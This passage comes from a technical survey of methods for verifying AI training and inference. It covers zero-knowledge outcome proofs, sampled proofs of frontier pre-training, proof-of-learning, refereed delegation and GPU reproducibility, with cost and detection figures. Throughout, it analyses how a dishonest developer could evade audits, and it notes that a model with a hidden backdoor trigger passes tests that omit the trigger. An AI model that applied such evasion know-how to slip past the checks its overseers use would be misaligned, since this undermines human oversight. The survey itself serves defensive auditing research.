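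Such a proof does not show which procedure was used, but for these models it can be better than a proof of execution. A trainer who runs the declared procedure faithfully may still steer the result by trying many seeds or choosing a convenient starting point. If the weights are proven to be near the only minimum, those choices can move them by no more than the proven distance. If the developer in the test case secretly started from a model trained on the patient records, the final weights would still be almost the same as if it had used only the committed data. Its denial that it used the records might be false, but they would have had hardly any effect on the model, unless the developer had put rewritten versions of them into the committed data.

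Convexity can also reduce the computation needed to verify privacy. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives a private training algorithm for convex problems. Verifying its privacy guarantee takes less computation than training with the fastest known algorithm. With n examples and d weights, verification requires n gradients and about d × log₂ n random numbers. For a million examples and 1,000 weights, it requires a million gradients and about 20,000 random numbers.

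None of this carries over to large language models. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the models at those minima can behave differently, so a small gradient does not identify one particular model. Developers also usually stop training well before reaching any minimum.

### Proving the loss on texts the auditor picks

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the outcome proof from the first section, works for language models because it proves the value of a single number, the committed model's loss on a set of texts. The auditor chooses the scoring method and the acceptable range of scores before the model is committed, and picks the texts afterward.

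The score can be something other than the ordinary loss. A fairness audit can use the gap between the model's losses on texts about two groups, and a safety audit can use how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests.

The proof covers only a forward pass, so the time needed to generate it does not depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report that, for texts of 512 tokens, proving on one A100 takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but later audits of the same model can reuse the commitment.

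Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on made-up numbers in matrices of the right sizes and added up the results, rather than running complete proofs of real models. They measured the matrix products directly but estimated some of the other times by interpolation. A complete proof also has to join these parts and move data between them, so it would probably take longer.

A single 512-token text is also a small sample, and the loss varies from text to text. An auditor testing a 13-billion-weight model on 100,000 tokens would need about 195 such proofs, taking seven hours at the reported speed. That is still a tiny fraction of the time needed to prove the training.

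### Testing the denial

Suppose the developer trains on the patient records, commits to the finished model and promises that it will reach a certain loss on medical texts. The auditor picks the texts, the model reaches the promised loss and the proof is valid. Yet the developer's denial that it used the records is false, and the records may even have helped the model reach the target.

Testing the model on the patient records themselves may not expose the lie. The developer knows which records it used, so before committing, it could train the model further to raise its loss on them until they looked like records the model had never seen. Picking the test texts after the commitment does not prevent this, because the developer can guess that the auditor will choose the banned records.

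A broader test would also fail to show where the training data came from. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A drop that large would be good evidence that a developer had used medical data, but training on published journals could have the same effect as training on stolen records. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as evidence of where a model came from.

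### When the result matters more

An outcome proof is better when the verifier cares about what the model does. A hospital buying a diagnostic model wants to know how accurate it is on patients like its own. A proof that the developer ran the declared training correctly would not help much, because correct training can produce a poor model. The table compares the two kinds of proof on five questions.

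| Question | Proof of the procedure | Outcome proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did the service train on all of my data? | Answers it, if the proof covers every step | Weak evidence, since a model can reach the target without some of the data |
| Does the model reveal little about any one person? | Answers it, if the proof covers the clipping, the noise and the choice of batches | Cannot answer it |
| Is the model as accurate as the seller claims? | Does not answer it | Answers it for the tested texts |
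| Does the model work equally well for two groups? | Does not answer it | Answers it for the tested texts |
| Did the developer train on the patient records? | Answers it for the proven run, with a further proof that the records are not in the dataset | Weak evidence |

An outcome proof needs only the finished weights, so it can also cover a model whose training nobody recorded. A proof of execution needs the data, the seeds and the intermediate states, and for many existing models the developer may have deleted some of them.

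The main weakness of proving only the result is that the proof covers only the inputs the auditor tried. A model with a hidden trigger would pass every test that did not contain the trigger. To check a safety rule, the auditor therefore has to choose tests that would expose the dangerous behaviour. The developer also sees the test texts during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model.

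## Committing to every step and proving a random sample

Proving every step of a frontier run would cost at least 72 times as much as the training, even if the prover were as fast as the best inference prover. Proving a random sample costs far less but gives less certainty. The trainer publishes Merkle roots of the intermediate values at every step. An auditor then picks some of those values at random, and the trainer proves only that these are correct.

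In the earlier example, a supplier multiplied A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returned a product C with 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner. Suppose the supplier has published the Merkle roots of A, B and C, and the auditor picks the bottom right entry. The supplier has to prove that it knows a row of A, a column of B and an entry of C that match the roots, and that the row times the column gives the entry. It can't, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50 and the committed entry is 51. If the auditor had picked any of the other three entries, the proof would have succeeded.

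One sample therefore catches this error a quarter of the time, while Freivalds' test almost always catches it. But Freivalds' test can reject honest work when the GPU rounds its results. A sampled check avoids this because the prover can add up the products for one entry in the same order as the GPU, rounding at each addition.

The auditor must wait until the trainer has committed before choosing which steps to check, and the trainer must have no influence over the choice. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system that re-runs random pieces of a training run instead of proving them. It can take its random numbers from the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which doesn't exist until after the trainer has committed. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar system, the trainer publishes a Merkle root of its saved states before anyone randomly selects which stretches of training to check.

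The Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover gets its random numbers by hashing its own messages, is unsafe for choosing the sample. In an ordinary proof, a cheater would need an astronomical number of attempts to get favourable numbers, but a random sample often misses the cheating, so a cheater can retry until it does. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this on GPT-2. They falsified a value shared by two of 25 parts of the computation and let a hash choose three parts to prove. A cheater who committed again until the hash chose other parts needed 1.35 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

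### A design for frontier pre-training

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a sampled proof for the pre-training of dense models, in which every weight works on every token. Their figures are for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash described in the first section, which covers the specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer runs one full training step on them and proves it. This shows that the trainer can really run the procedure it committed to.
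2. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors (tables of numbers) per layer at every step. These are the layer's input and output, the output of its attention part, and the queries, keys and values from which attention computes its scores. Each step's roots go into a hash chain, where every link includes the hash of the one before, so the trainer can't change an old root without changing all later links.
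3. A device that belongs to the auditor sits on the cables between the servers and hashes the traffic.
4. The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training starts. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
5. For each chosen step, the trainer loads the saved weights, re-runs the step on its GPUs and gives the results to the prover. The proof shows that the sampled numbers match the published roots and that the declared operations, including the GPU's rounding, turn the inputs into the outputs.

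Without the device in step 3, all the evidence would come from the trainer, which could publish consistent roots for a run that never took place and use its GPUs for something else. With the device, a number sent between two servers has to appear under both the trainer's root and the device's root, and the proof opens both. But the device can't record data that GPUs exchange inside a single server.

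Storage restricts when the auditor can ask for proofs. The trainer keeps copies of the weights for only the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. Sampling from the whole run at the end would require the trainer to keep every copy or recompute the missing ones exactly. Otherwise, the auditor has to sample each stretch of training and collect the proofs before the trainer deletes the data. If the trainer can't answer a challenge, it fails the audit. The auditor must not pick a replacement step, because a cheater could then claim to have lost the data for any step that would expose it.

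The proofs can also enforce a limit on total computation, such as a legal threshold. Each proof adds the operations in its step to a public running total and shows that the total is still below a limit the trainer published in advance.

### What a challenge would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this would come from making GPU results exactly repeatable, which the next section covers. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5%. For every 2,048 tokens, the six tensors total about 275 megabytes per layer and 35 gigabytes for the whole model.

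All six tensors come from the forward pass. To check the backward pass, the auditor also needs roots of the gradients. Such roots are published in the paper's small worked example, but the paper's estimate of the hashing required leaves them out.

The auditor can ask for proofs of different sizes. The estimates assume that each GPU proves a million constraints per second and costs $2 per hour.

| What the trainer proves | Constraints | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
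|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Up to 2 × 10^10 | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 10^11 | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 6 × 10^11 | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full step | 2.6 × 10^13 | 7 hours | $14,000 |

At a million constraints per second, the full step takes 26 million seconds, or about 7,200 GPU-hours. Proving every multiply-add for the same 2,048 tokens, at 90 constraints each, would take about 2.2 × 10^17 constraints. Sampling the entries therefore reduces the work about 8,600 times. (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give 82,000 times, which doesn't follow from their own figure of 90 constraints.)

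Even so, in a run of 30 million GPU-hours and a million steps, the proof takes 240 times as many GPU-hours as the step it checks. It also covers only 2,048 of the roughly 16 million tokens in the step. Every entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all 16 million. Checking 4,605 entries of each weight gradient for the full batch would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours, more than 200 times the estimate for 2,048 tokens. To avoid this, the auditor would have to pick a few passages of text at random and check only their share of the gradient, and could miss cheating in the others.

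The design is affordable only because the auditor asks for few large proofs. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six layers each and ten of full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget.

### The chance of catching a cheater

For most matrix products, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries of the result. If the trainer has falsified a share f of the entries, the chance that every sample misses them is (1 − f)^4,605. For attention outputs, the auditor checks only 500 entries, because the GPU never stores the attention scores and the prover has to recompute a whole row of them for each sampled entry.

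| Share of entries falsified | Chance of detection, 4,605 samples | Chance of detection, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All but certain (misses 1 in 10^20) | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, 0.01% is about 27,000 entries. How much a trainer could achieve by changing so few is an open question, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Checking more samples would help catch such changes, but the number needed grows as the share of changed entries shrinks. Catching a change to 0.1% of the entries with the same near certainty as a change to 1% takes 46,052 samples and ten times as many constraints as the 1% case.

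The auditor also has to pick a step in which the trainer cheated. Suppose the trainer cheated in a share a of the steps, and checking such a step exposes the cheating with probability c. If the auditor checks s random steps, the chance of catching the trainer is

1 − (1 − a × c)^s

The next table assumes that checking a bad step always exposes it (c = 1), in a run of 100,000 steps.

| Steps with cheating | 10 full steps checked ($140,000) | 100 steps ($1.4 million) | 1,000 steps ($14 million) |
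|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even small falsifications are easier to catch when the trainer repeats them over many steps. If the trainer falsifies 0.01% of the entries of one matrix in 1% of the steps, checking one of those bad steps exposes the cheating only 37% of the time, but checking 1,000 randomly chosen steps from the whole run exposes it 97.5% of the time.

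The paper's low cost estimate and its strong security guarantee assume different numbers of checked steps. The security analysis assumes that the auditor checks 1,000 steps and that the trainer cheated in 1% of all training steps, so the trainer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection. But 1,000 full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, more than the 10% of the training budget that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers would accept. The $326,000 plan includes only ten full-step proofs, which would catch the same trainer less than 10% of the time.

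The plan's 10,000 single-operation proofs make up for this only if the cheating leaves false results throughout a step. A careful cheater could falsify one matrix product in each bad step and compute everything after it correctly from the false result. A step has about 2,600 matrix products, so if the cheater did this in 1% of the steps, the 10,000 proofs would have only about a 4% chance of detecting the cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their scheme as "detection-grade" and acknowledge that the auditor would probably miss a single, carefully chosen bad step.

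Sampling works much better against a trainer who hides the size of a run, because such cheating has to be large. A trainer who used ten times as much data as it committed to would be using undeclared examples in nine steps out of ten. Checking whether the input came from the committed dataset at two random steps would catch this 99% of the time. If the trainer used only 10% more data, the auditor would need 49 checks to reach the same rate. A wider model would not fit the committed shape of the weights, and the device on the network would count any extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a limit on total computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

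The developer who denies using patient records can cheat on a much smaller scale. If it trained on the records, every activation and gradient would be correct for the data it used, and the only false claim would be that the examples came from the committed dataset. Checking that claim for one example takes little compute, since the check consists mostly of Merkle paths. If the records made up 1% of the training examples, checking about 460 random examples would find at least one record 99% of the time. If they made up 0.01%, the same chance of finding one would require about 46,000 checks.

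Another option is to sample steps but prove each chosen step completely. This would require a developer willing to train in whole numbers and a prover that handled training as efficiently as FlashProve handles inference, which nobody has built. If proving a step took 72 to 94 times as much computation as running it, proving 1,000 steps out of a million would add 7.2 to 9.4% to the computation needed for training, and a developer could not cheat within those steps undetected.

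### Measured results for inference

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies sampled proofs to language models' answers. The prover hashes 192 tables of activations from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The verifier then picks one output number at random. The prover reveals it along with the weights and activations that produced it, and the verifier recomputes the number. The verifier picks one of those activations at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check.

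The protocol is so fast partly because it proves less than zkLLM does. The verifier sees the revealed weights and activations, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge. It also targets one kind of cheating, in which the server runs a different model. Tests found measurable differences between the chat and base versions of Llama 2, whose weights are similar, in all 32 blocks. In tests with activations forged to fit the promised model, all of the roughly 3.5 million random paths checked exposed the forgery.

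A server that changes a single activation is much harder to catch. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one, so the verifier would need about 19,000 paths to have a 99% chance of finding it. Whether the protocol can protect language models against every kind of cheating remains an open problem.

Lim and Yong took an approach closer to the training proposal. They divide a model's computation into chunks, commit to the values that pass between them, and produce a full proof for a few random chunks. They always prove the first and last chunks too, which ties the proof to the prompt and the answer. The table gives their results for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and for the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion. The last column is the chance that the random sample includes one particular false chunk other than the first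 or last.

| Model | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Time to check | Chance of finding one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.9 MB | 1.7 s | 11% |
| TinyLlama | 12 of 47 | 325 s | 5.3 MB | 3.7 s | 22% |
| TinyLlama | All 47 | 1,256 s | 27 MB | 17.7 s | 100% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | 46 s | 1.9% |

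For TinyLlama, proving 15% of the chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them, so proving time fell more slowly than coverage. The tests ran the proofs on ordinary processors and were limited to eight tokens of text. For the larger model, computing the answer in whole numbers took another 13.5 hours. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge.

Sampling worked in Kilian's early proofs because the proofs were highly redundant. Lim and Yong point out that their own commitments lack this redundancy, so a false chunk does not affect the others and a random sample can miss it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the theory behind redundant proofs to support their design, but their trainer also commits to the plain values, so the design has the same weakness.

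For inference, repeated audits can make up for a low chance of detection. If each audit has a 1.9% chance of detecting cheating, a provider who cheats the same way every time has a 95% chance of being caught within 160 independent audits. Lim and Yong calculate that, if the auditor checks every answer, a fine of 54 times the gain from cheating would be enough to deter a provider who cares only about money. A developer trains a frontier model only once, so repeated audits help only if the cheating continues over many training steps.

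### What nobody has shown for training

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is a design, and most of its figures are estimates. They list thirteen open problems. Several of these, along with some of the caveats they attach to their figures, could change the costs or the guarantee:

- **Backpropagation.** If proving a full language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Nobody has done it yet, and their planned first test uses a model about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the cost estimates.
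- **Proving speed.** Like the 90 constraints per multiply-add, the rate of a million constraints per second is an estimate, and they say it may be optimistic.
- **Hashing during training.** Nobody has tested the estimated overhead on a realistic workload.
- **Reading the network traffic.** The auditor's device records bytes, and someone has to work out which numbers they represent. NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format for this, and some messages contain only partial sums.
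- **The device itself.** It would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and rival governments would want hardware that both sides can inspect.
- **Hardware faults.** GPUs occasionally compute a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. If the auditor picked an affected step, an honest trainer's re-run would not match its published roots, which would look like cheating.
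- **Other kinds of training.** The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, all of which are common at the frontier.

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of committing to every step while training a model with 2 billion weights. Their method replays random updates instead of proving them. Recording a fingerprint of every update made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. The fingerprints cover the weights, the optimiser's state and the data but not activations, so this result doesn't directly test the estimate of 2 to 10%. The largest slowdown is still above that range, for a model 200 times smaller.

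Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if researchers in cryptography, hardware and machine learning coordinate their work. They compare this with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Wang has since received funding for follow-up work on the theory. Wang writes in the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), that the project would most likely fail by finding only secure protocols that need too much computation and lighter ones that attackers can defeat. In that case, Wang would try to map the trade-off between computation and security, and possibly prove that some combinations are impossible.

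## Re-running the training instead of proving it

A verifier who is allowed to see the weights and the data can check the training without a cryptographic proof. The verifier repeats some of the training, or has another party repeat all of it, and compares the results. The developer gives up the secrecy that a zero-knowledge proof would provide, and several of these schemes rely on experiments instead of a proof of soundness.

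### Saved states and a tolerance

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals and the verifier repeats the updates in some of those intervals. An interval passes if the verifier's weights are within a tolerance of the saved ones. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the verifier picks the intervals with the largest weight changes, on the assumption that honest training usually changes the weights only slightly.

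In the one-weight network from the first section, the record would contain the weights 2, 1.94, 1.8908 and 1.8505. Suppose the verifier repeats the second step on a different chip and gets 1.8907. With a tolerance of 0.001, it accepts. If the trainer had recorded 1.8 after the second step, the difference would be about 0.09 and the verifier would reject the interval.

Frequent saves of the weights take up a lot of space. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh calculate in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that, for one stretch of GPT-2 training, proof-of-learning would store 2.78 gigabytes and their own method about 20 megabytes. Saving less often takes less space, but small numerical differences then have more steps to grow, so the tolerance has to be larger.

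Proof-of-learning has no soundness proof, only the expectation that faking a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. The verifier accepts any record close enough to its own replay, and nobody has shown that only honest training can produce such a record. Srivastava and colleagues report that later work found ways to pass the check without honest training.

### Checking the training data

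Choi and colleagues added a test of whether the trainer used the declared data. A model temporarily memorises the examples it has just seen, so if the declared order is true, each saved state should predict its most recent batches unusually well. Examples that the trainer declared but skipped would not show this effect.

The test works much less well when the trainer adds data, because the model still memorises the declared examples and the record looks normal. Liu and Sharma found in tests that the approach could not reliably detect added data. The developer who denies using patient records is in this position, since its declared data are genuine and the records are extra. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that the method works only for supervised learning, where the examples come with the right answers, and that models may not always memorise recent data.

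Baker and colleagues list other ways to examine the data. A verifier could compare its word frequencies with those of ordinary text, measure how well a trusted model predicts it, or have an AI model read it and flag anything suspicious. The developer could also show where a random sample of the data came from, for example by giving each text's position in a large public dataset. These checks might expose patient records that the developer had encoded as something else, but they would be much weaker against records that another model had rewritten as ordinary medical prose.

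### Making a false record harder to write

Baker and colleagues combine replay and data checks in a scheme they call partial workload re-execution. The verifier needs to establish that a training record is both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if running the declared training gives the declared results, which the verifier checks by replaying random parts of it. A record is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it except by running that training. Replay doesn't establish uniqueness, so the scheme adds constraints that an honest record would satisfy anyway and a false one might not.

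| Constraint | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order come from random numbers the developer cannot choose | Starting from a convenient model, or arranging data to produce a chosen result |
| The developer's total computation is limited and accounted for | Spending a lot of computation on a false record |
| Activations and gradients must match, as well as weights | Writing a record that is right only at the saved states |
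| Values must match what a chip or a network device logged during training | Writing the record afterwards |
| Weights must not jump between saved states | Joining the records of different runs |
| The training code must have the structure of gradient descent | Submitting code that does something else |

If a record joins parts of different training runs, every step could be genuine except at the join, which replaying a random sample of steps would probably miss. Measuring the size of the weight change takes little compute, so the verifier can also do it for every interval in the record.

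The constraint on code addresses a different problem. A program that the developer describes as training could copy weights from a hidden store instead of computing gradients, and a replay of that program would reproduce its results perfectly. The verifier can therefore require every update to have the form

W(t+1) = W(t) + u(g₁, …, g_t)

Here each g is the gradient of a loss on a batch, and u is a short formula that turns the gradients into an update. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. The verifier can also replace the developer's backward pass with one it knows to be correct.

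Random data order works for pre-training on a fixed dataset, but not when the model generates its own data during training, as it often does in reinforcement learning. The verifier would then have to check how the developer generated the data. Baker and colleagues describe the whole approach as heuristic. Researchers have done only limited experiments, it is unclear which constraints are enough, and someone could find a new attack.

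### Why honest runs differ

The tolerance in proof-of-learning exists because two honest runs on GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Srivastava and colleagues identify two features of GPUs that change the order:

- A GPU divides each sum among many threads, and GPU models with different numbers of processing units divide it differently.
- The time a thread takes to fetch a number depends on where the number is in memory, which affects when the thread runs and what it adds next.

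Software settings can make repeated runs identical on one type of GPU, but not across types. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seeds and settings, and the weights diverged. Across five types of GPU, the standard random number generator in PyTorch, a widely used training library, produced identical numbers from the same seed only when a program requested at most 40,960 at a time.

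The drift is small compared with other kinds of variation. In tests, the average distance between the weights of two models trained on different GPUs was 1.1, while changing the order of the data gave a distance of 133. But a hash changes completely if one bit of the weights changes, so a verifier on a different GPU cannot compare hashes. It has to either accept weights within a tolerance or eliminate the drift.

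### What exact repetition costs

The solution with the least overhead is for the trainer and verifier to use the same type of GPU, with software settings that make the training repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% with this approach.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that gives the same results on different GPUs. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps computes many entries at once, in any order, but always adds the terms of each sum in the same order. With RepOps, training the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took 67% longer on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and 374% longer on an older, smaller T4. LoRA fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight version took 126% longer. On the A100, the slowdown was larger for smaller models, because a fixed order leaves more of the chip idle when the matrices are small. DistilBERT, with 66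 million weights, took 312% longer to train.

RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and programs that run on one GPU. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit inputs, which is faster. The measured slowdown is relative to ordinary 32-bit training, so the slowdown relative to normal practice would be greater. On thousands of GPUs, the library would also have to fix the order in which the chips combine their partial results, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

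The method of Srivastava and colleagues lets each GPU add in its own order and corrects the result. Both parties compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the difference. Occasionally, the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With decimals, suppose that both parties round to one place:

- The trainer computes 2.4499 and rounds down to 2.4. The auditor computes 2.4501 and would round up to 2.5. The trainer has logged "down", so the auditor also uses 2.4.
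- The trainer computes 2.4001 and the auditor computes 2.3999. Both round to 2.4 without help. If the auditor followed a "down" in the log, it would get 2.3, so the trainer must log "ignore" when a number is already close to its rounded value.

With rounding and logging, the trainer and auditor got identical weights on all pairs of three GPU types, for a 23-million-weight ResNet-50 image network trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned 117-million-weight GPT-2. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the same program without rounding and logging, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the comparison program already computed in 64 bits, the slowdown relative to ordinary training is larger.

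The size of the logs is the main obstacle at scale. They take 1.6 bits for every number the layers produce, although the auditor used at most about 25 of the entries in a training step. For the 405-billion-weight Llama run, the sampled-proof design would hash six tensors per layer, which contain about 17 billion numbers in total for every 2,048 tokens. Logging just those numbers for 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) before compression, and ordinary compression shrank the logs by less than a fifth in the tests.

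### Two trainers and a referee

If honest runs are identical, a verifier can catch a cheater without re-running more than a tiny part of the training. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, who also helped to invent GKR, showed how in a method called refereed delegation, as Arun and colleagues describe. The client gives the same job to two trainers, and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee can be the client, using an ordinary computer. For a run of about a million steps (2^20), it works as follows:

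1. Both trainers start from the same weights, data and specification. Each hashes its state after every step, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and sends the root to the referee.
2. If the roots match, the client accepts the model.
3. If they differ, the referee asks both trainers for the hash of their state halfway through. If the two hashes match, the trainers must diverge somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the trainers diverge in the first half.
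4. The referee repeats this on the half it has picked. After 20 rounds, it has found a single step where the trainers agree on the state before and disagree on the state after.
5. The referee searches the operations inside that step in the same way, until it finds one where the trainers agree on the inputs and disagree on the output.
6. The referee runs that operation and rejects any trainer whose output is wrong.

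Suppose trainers A and B each run the one-weight network for three steps. A reports a final weight of 1.8505 and B reports 1.817. Both report 1.94 after the first step, but after the second, A reports 1.8908 and B reports 1.85. Within the second step, they agree on the output, 5.82, and its error, 0.82, but A reports a gradient of 4.92 and B reports 9. The referee computes 2 × 0.82 × 3 = 4.92 and rejects B, without running a whole training step.

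The client is guaranteed the correct model if at least one trainer is honest. Majority voting requires more honest trainers, since it fails when most of them cheat. But if both trainers cheat in the same way, their roots match and the client accepts a false result. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. The two trainers therefore have to be independent, and Arun and colleagues warn against trainers who might collude or who share a source of errors, such as the same data centre.

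The referee also has to treat a missing response as cheating, or cheaters could avoid being caught by not answering. It cannot distinguish cheating from the unreported errors that GPUs occasionally make. In a frontier run, these errors would almost certainly leave two honest trainers with different models, and the referee would reject the trainer whose chip made the first error. Trainers would need to detect and correct such errors during the run.

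Comparing weights exactly makes this method much more sensitive than allowing a tolerance. If the developer in the test case added one uncommitted patient record to a batch, a second trainer using only the committed data would almost certainly get different weights from that step onwards. The search would find that step, and the developer would have no Merkle path linking the record to the committed dataset.

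### Auditing only when someone complains

Srivastava and colleagues use the same search but start with only one trainer. They call the method "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it suspects cheating. If it does, an auditor repeats the whole run, and the search finds the step where the two diverge. A judge with little computing power can then check that step, which prevents a dishonest auditor from successfully accusing an honest trainer. The client can hire several auditors, and only one needs to be honest.

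Training and auditing VGG-11 this way took 6 seconds per step, compared with 15 to 22 minutes for the recursive proof system Kaizen. The method was 150 to 220 times faster, even though Kaizen used a simplified version of the network.

Kaizen produces far less data, because its proof doesn't grow with the run. The rounding logs grow by 1.2 megabytes per step and would reach 12 gigabytes after 10,000 steps. Kaizen also hides the weights and data, and it doesn't need a trustworthy auditor.

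When a number lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary, the auditor copies the choice in the trainer's log, so the trainer could try different choices and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choosing this way, since it would still have to train on the right data with the right settings. They leave open exactly how much the trainer could achieve.

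### Refereed delegation for large models

Hashing the state of a large model after every training step is too slow. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and its optimiser's averages took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. In their system, Verde, each trainer saves only a limited number of states, say 100 in a run of a million steps. The trainers send the hashes of all 100 states at once, and the referee finds the first one that differs. Both trainers then re-run that stretch of 10,000 steps from the last state they agree on and send 100 more hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. One more round finds the first step where their results differ.

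This takes three rounds of hashes instead of 20, and each trainer repeats about 1% of the run. For a model with 8 billion weights, the 100 saved copies take up a few terabytes. Saving 20 copies instead cuts the storage to a few hundred gigabytes but raises the repeated training to just over 5% of the run.

For the disputed step, each trainer lists every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs and settles the dispute according to what differs:

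- **The operation itself.** The referee compares both versions with the model that the client specified.
- **An input.** The input must come from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operation that both trainers agree on. The referee asks for a Merkle path, or for the record of the earlier operation, and only the honest trainer can supply one that fits.
- **An output.** The referee recomputes the operation, or splits it into smaller ones and continues the search.

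Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. The referee can divide the largest matrix products in attention into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The trainers do most of the computation. Two runs with RepOps would take about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run for the 1-billion-weight model on an A100. Arun and colleagues put the total below ten times that of an ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Proofs have since come to need much less computation, but even at FlashProve's factor of 72 for inference, a proof would take over 20 times as much as the two runs.

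### A tolerance measured on gradients

*OVIG* (2026) describes a way to verify fine-tuning on different GPUs without requiring identical results. To set the tolerance, the researchers measured how much honest runs differ. They ran the same training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the largest difference for each number in the gradient. They used about two dozen percentiles of these differences, such as the median and the 95th, as limits, and multiplied each limit by three to allow for conditions they hadn't tested. If the median difference between honest runs was 0.0001, for example, an audit would accept a median of up to 0.0003.

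The trainer commits to saved states at regular points, for example every 2,000 steps, and committee members replay a random selection of the intervals between them. For each replayed interval, a member computes the gradient of the same batch at the trainer's weights and at the weights from its own replay. The interval passes only if the differences between the two gradients are within the limit at every percentile. A single distance could miss a large change to a few numbers, which would show up in the upper percentiles.

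Honest runs rarely failed. Before the limits were tripled, at most 0.43% of the intervals in any test exceeded them, and the worst result with the tripled limits was 1.1%, when the designers reused limits from one dataset on another. The audit caught every instance of four kinds of cheating:

- leaving out a tenth of each batch;
- reusing an old gradient;
- computing in lower precision than declared;
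- changing part of the input.

The designers also simulated a trainer who knew the limits and pushed the gradient right up to them to change 100 predictions, chosen because they were easiest to change. The table shows the share that changed for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The other checks are the designers' simplified versions of earlier schemes.

| Check | Interval | Predictions changed |
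|---|---|---|
| None | — | 86% |
| Memorisation of recent data | 10 steps | 86% |
| Distance between weights | 1 step | 0% |
| Distance between weights | 100 steps | 13% |
| Distance between weights | 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Limits on gradient differences | 2,000 steps | 0% |

These results come from small batches, where changing a single input token for Qwen3-4B typically produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit. In a frontier run with 16 million tokens per step, one changed token would affect the gradient far less, and the difference could easily fall within the limit. A few patient records might therefore go unnoticed even if the committee replayed the right interval.

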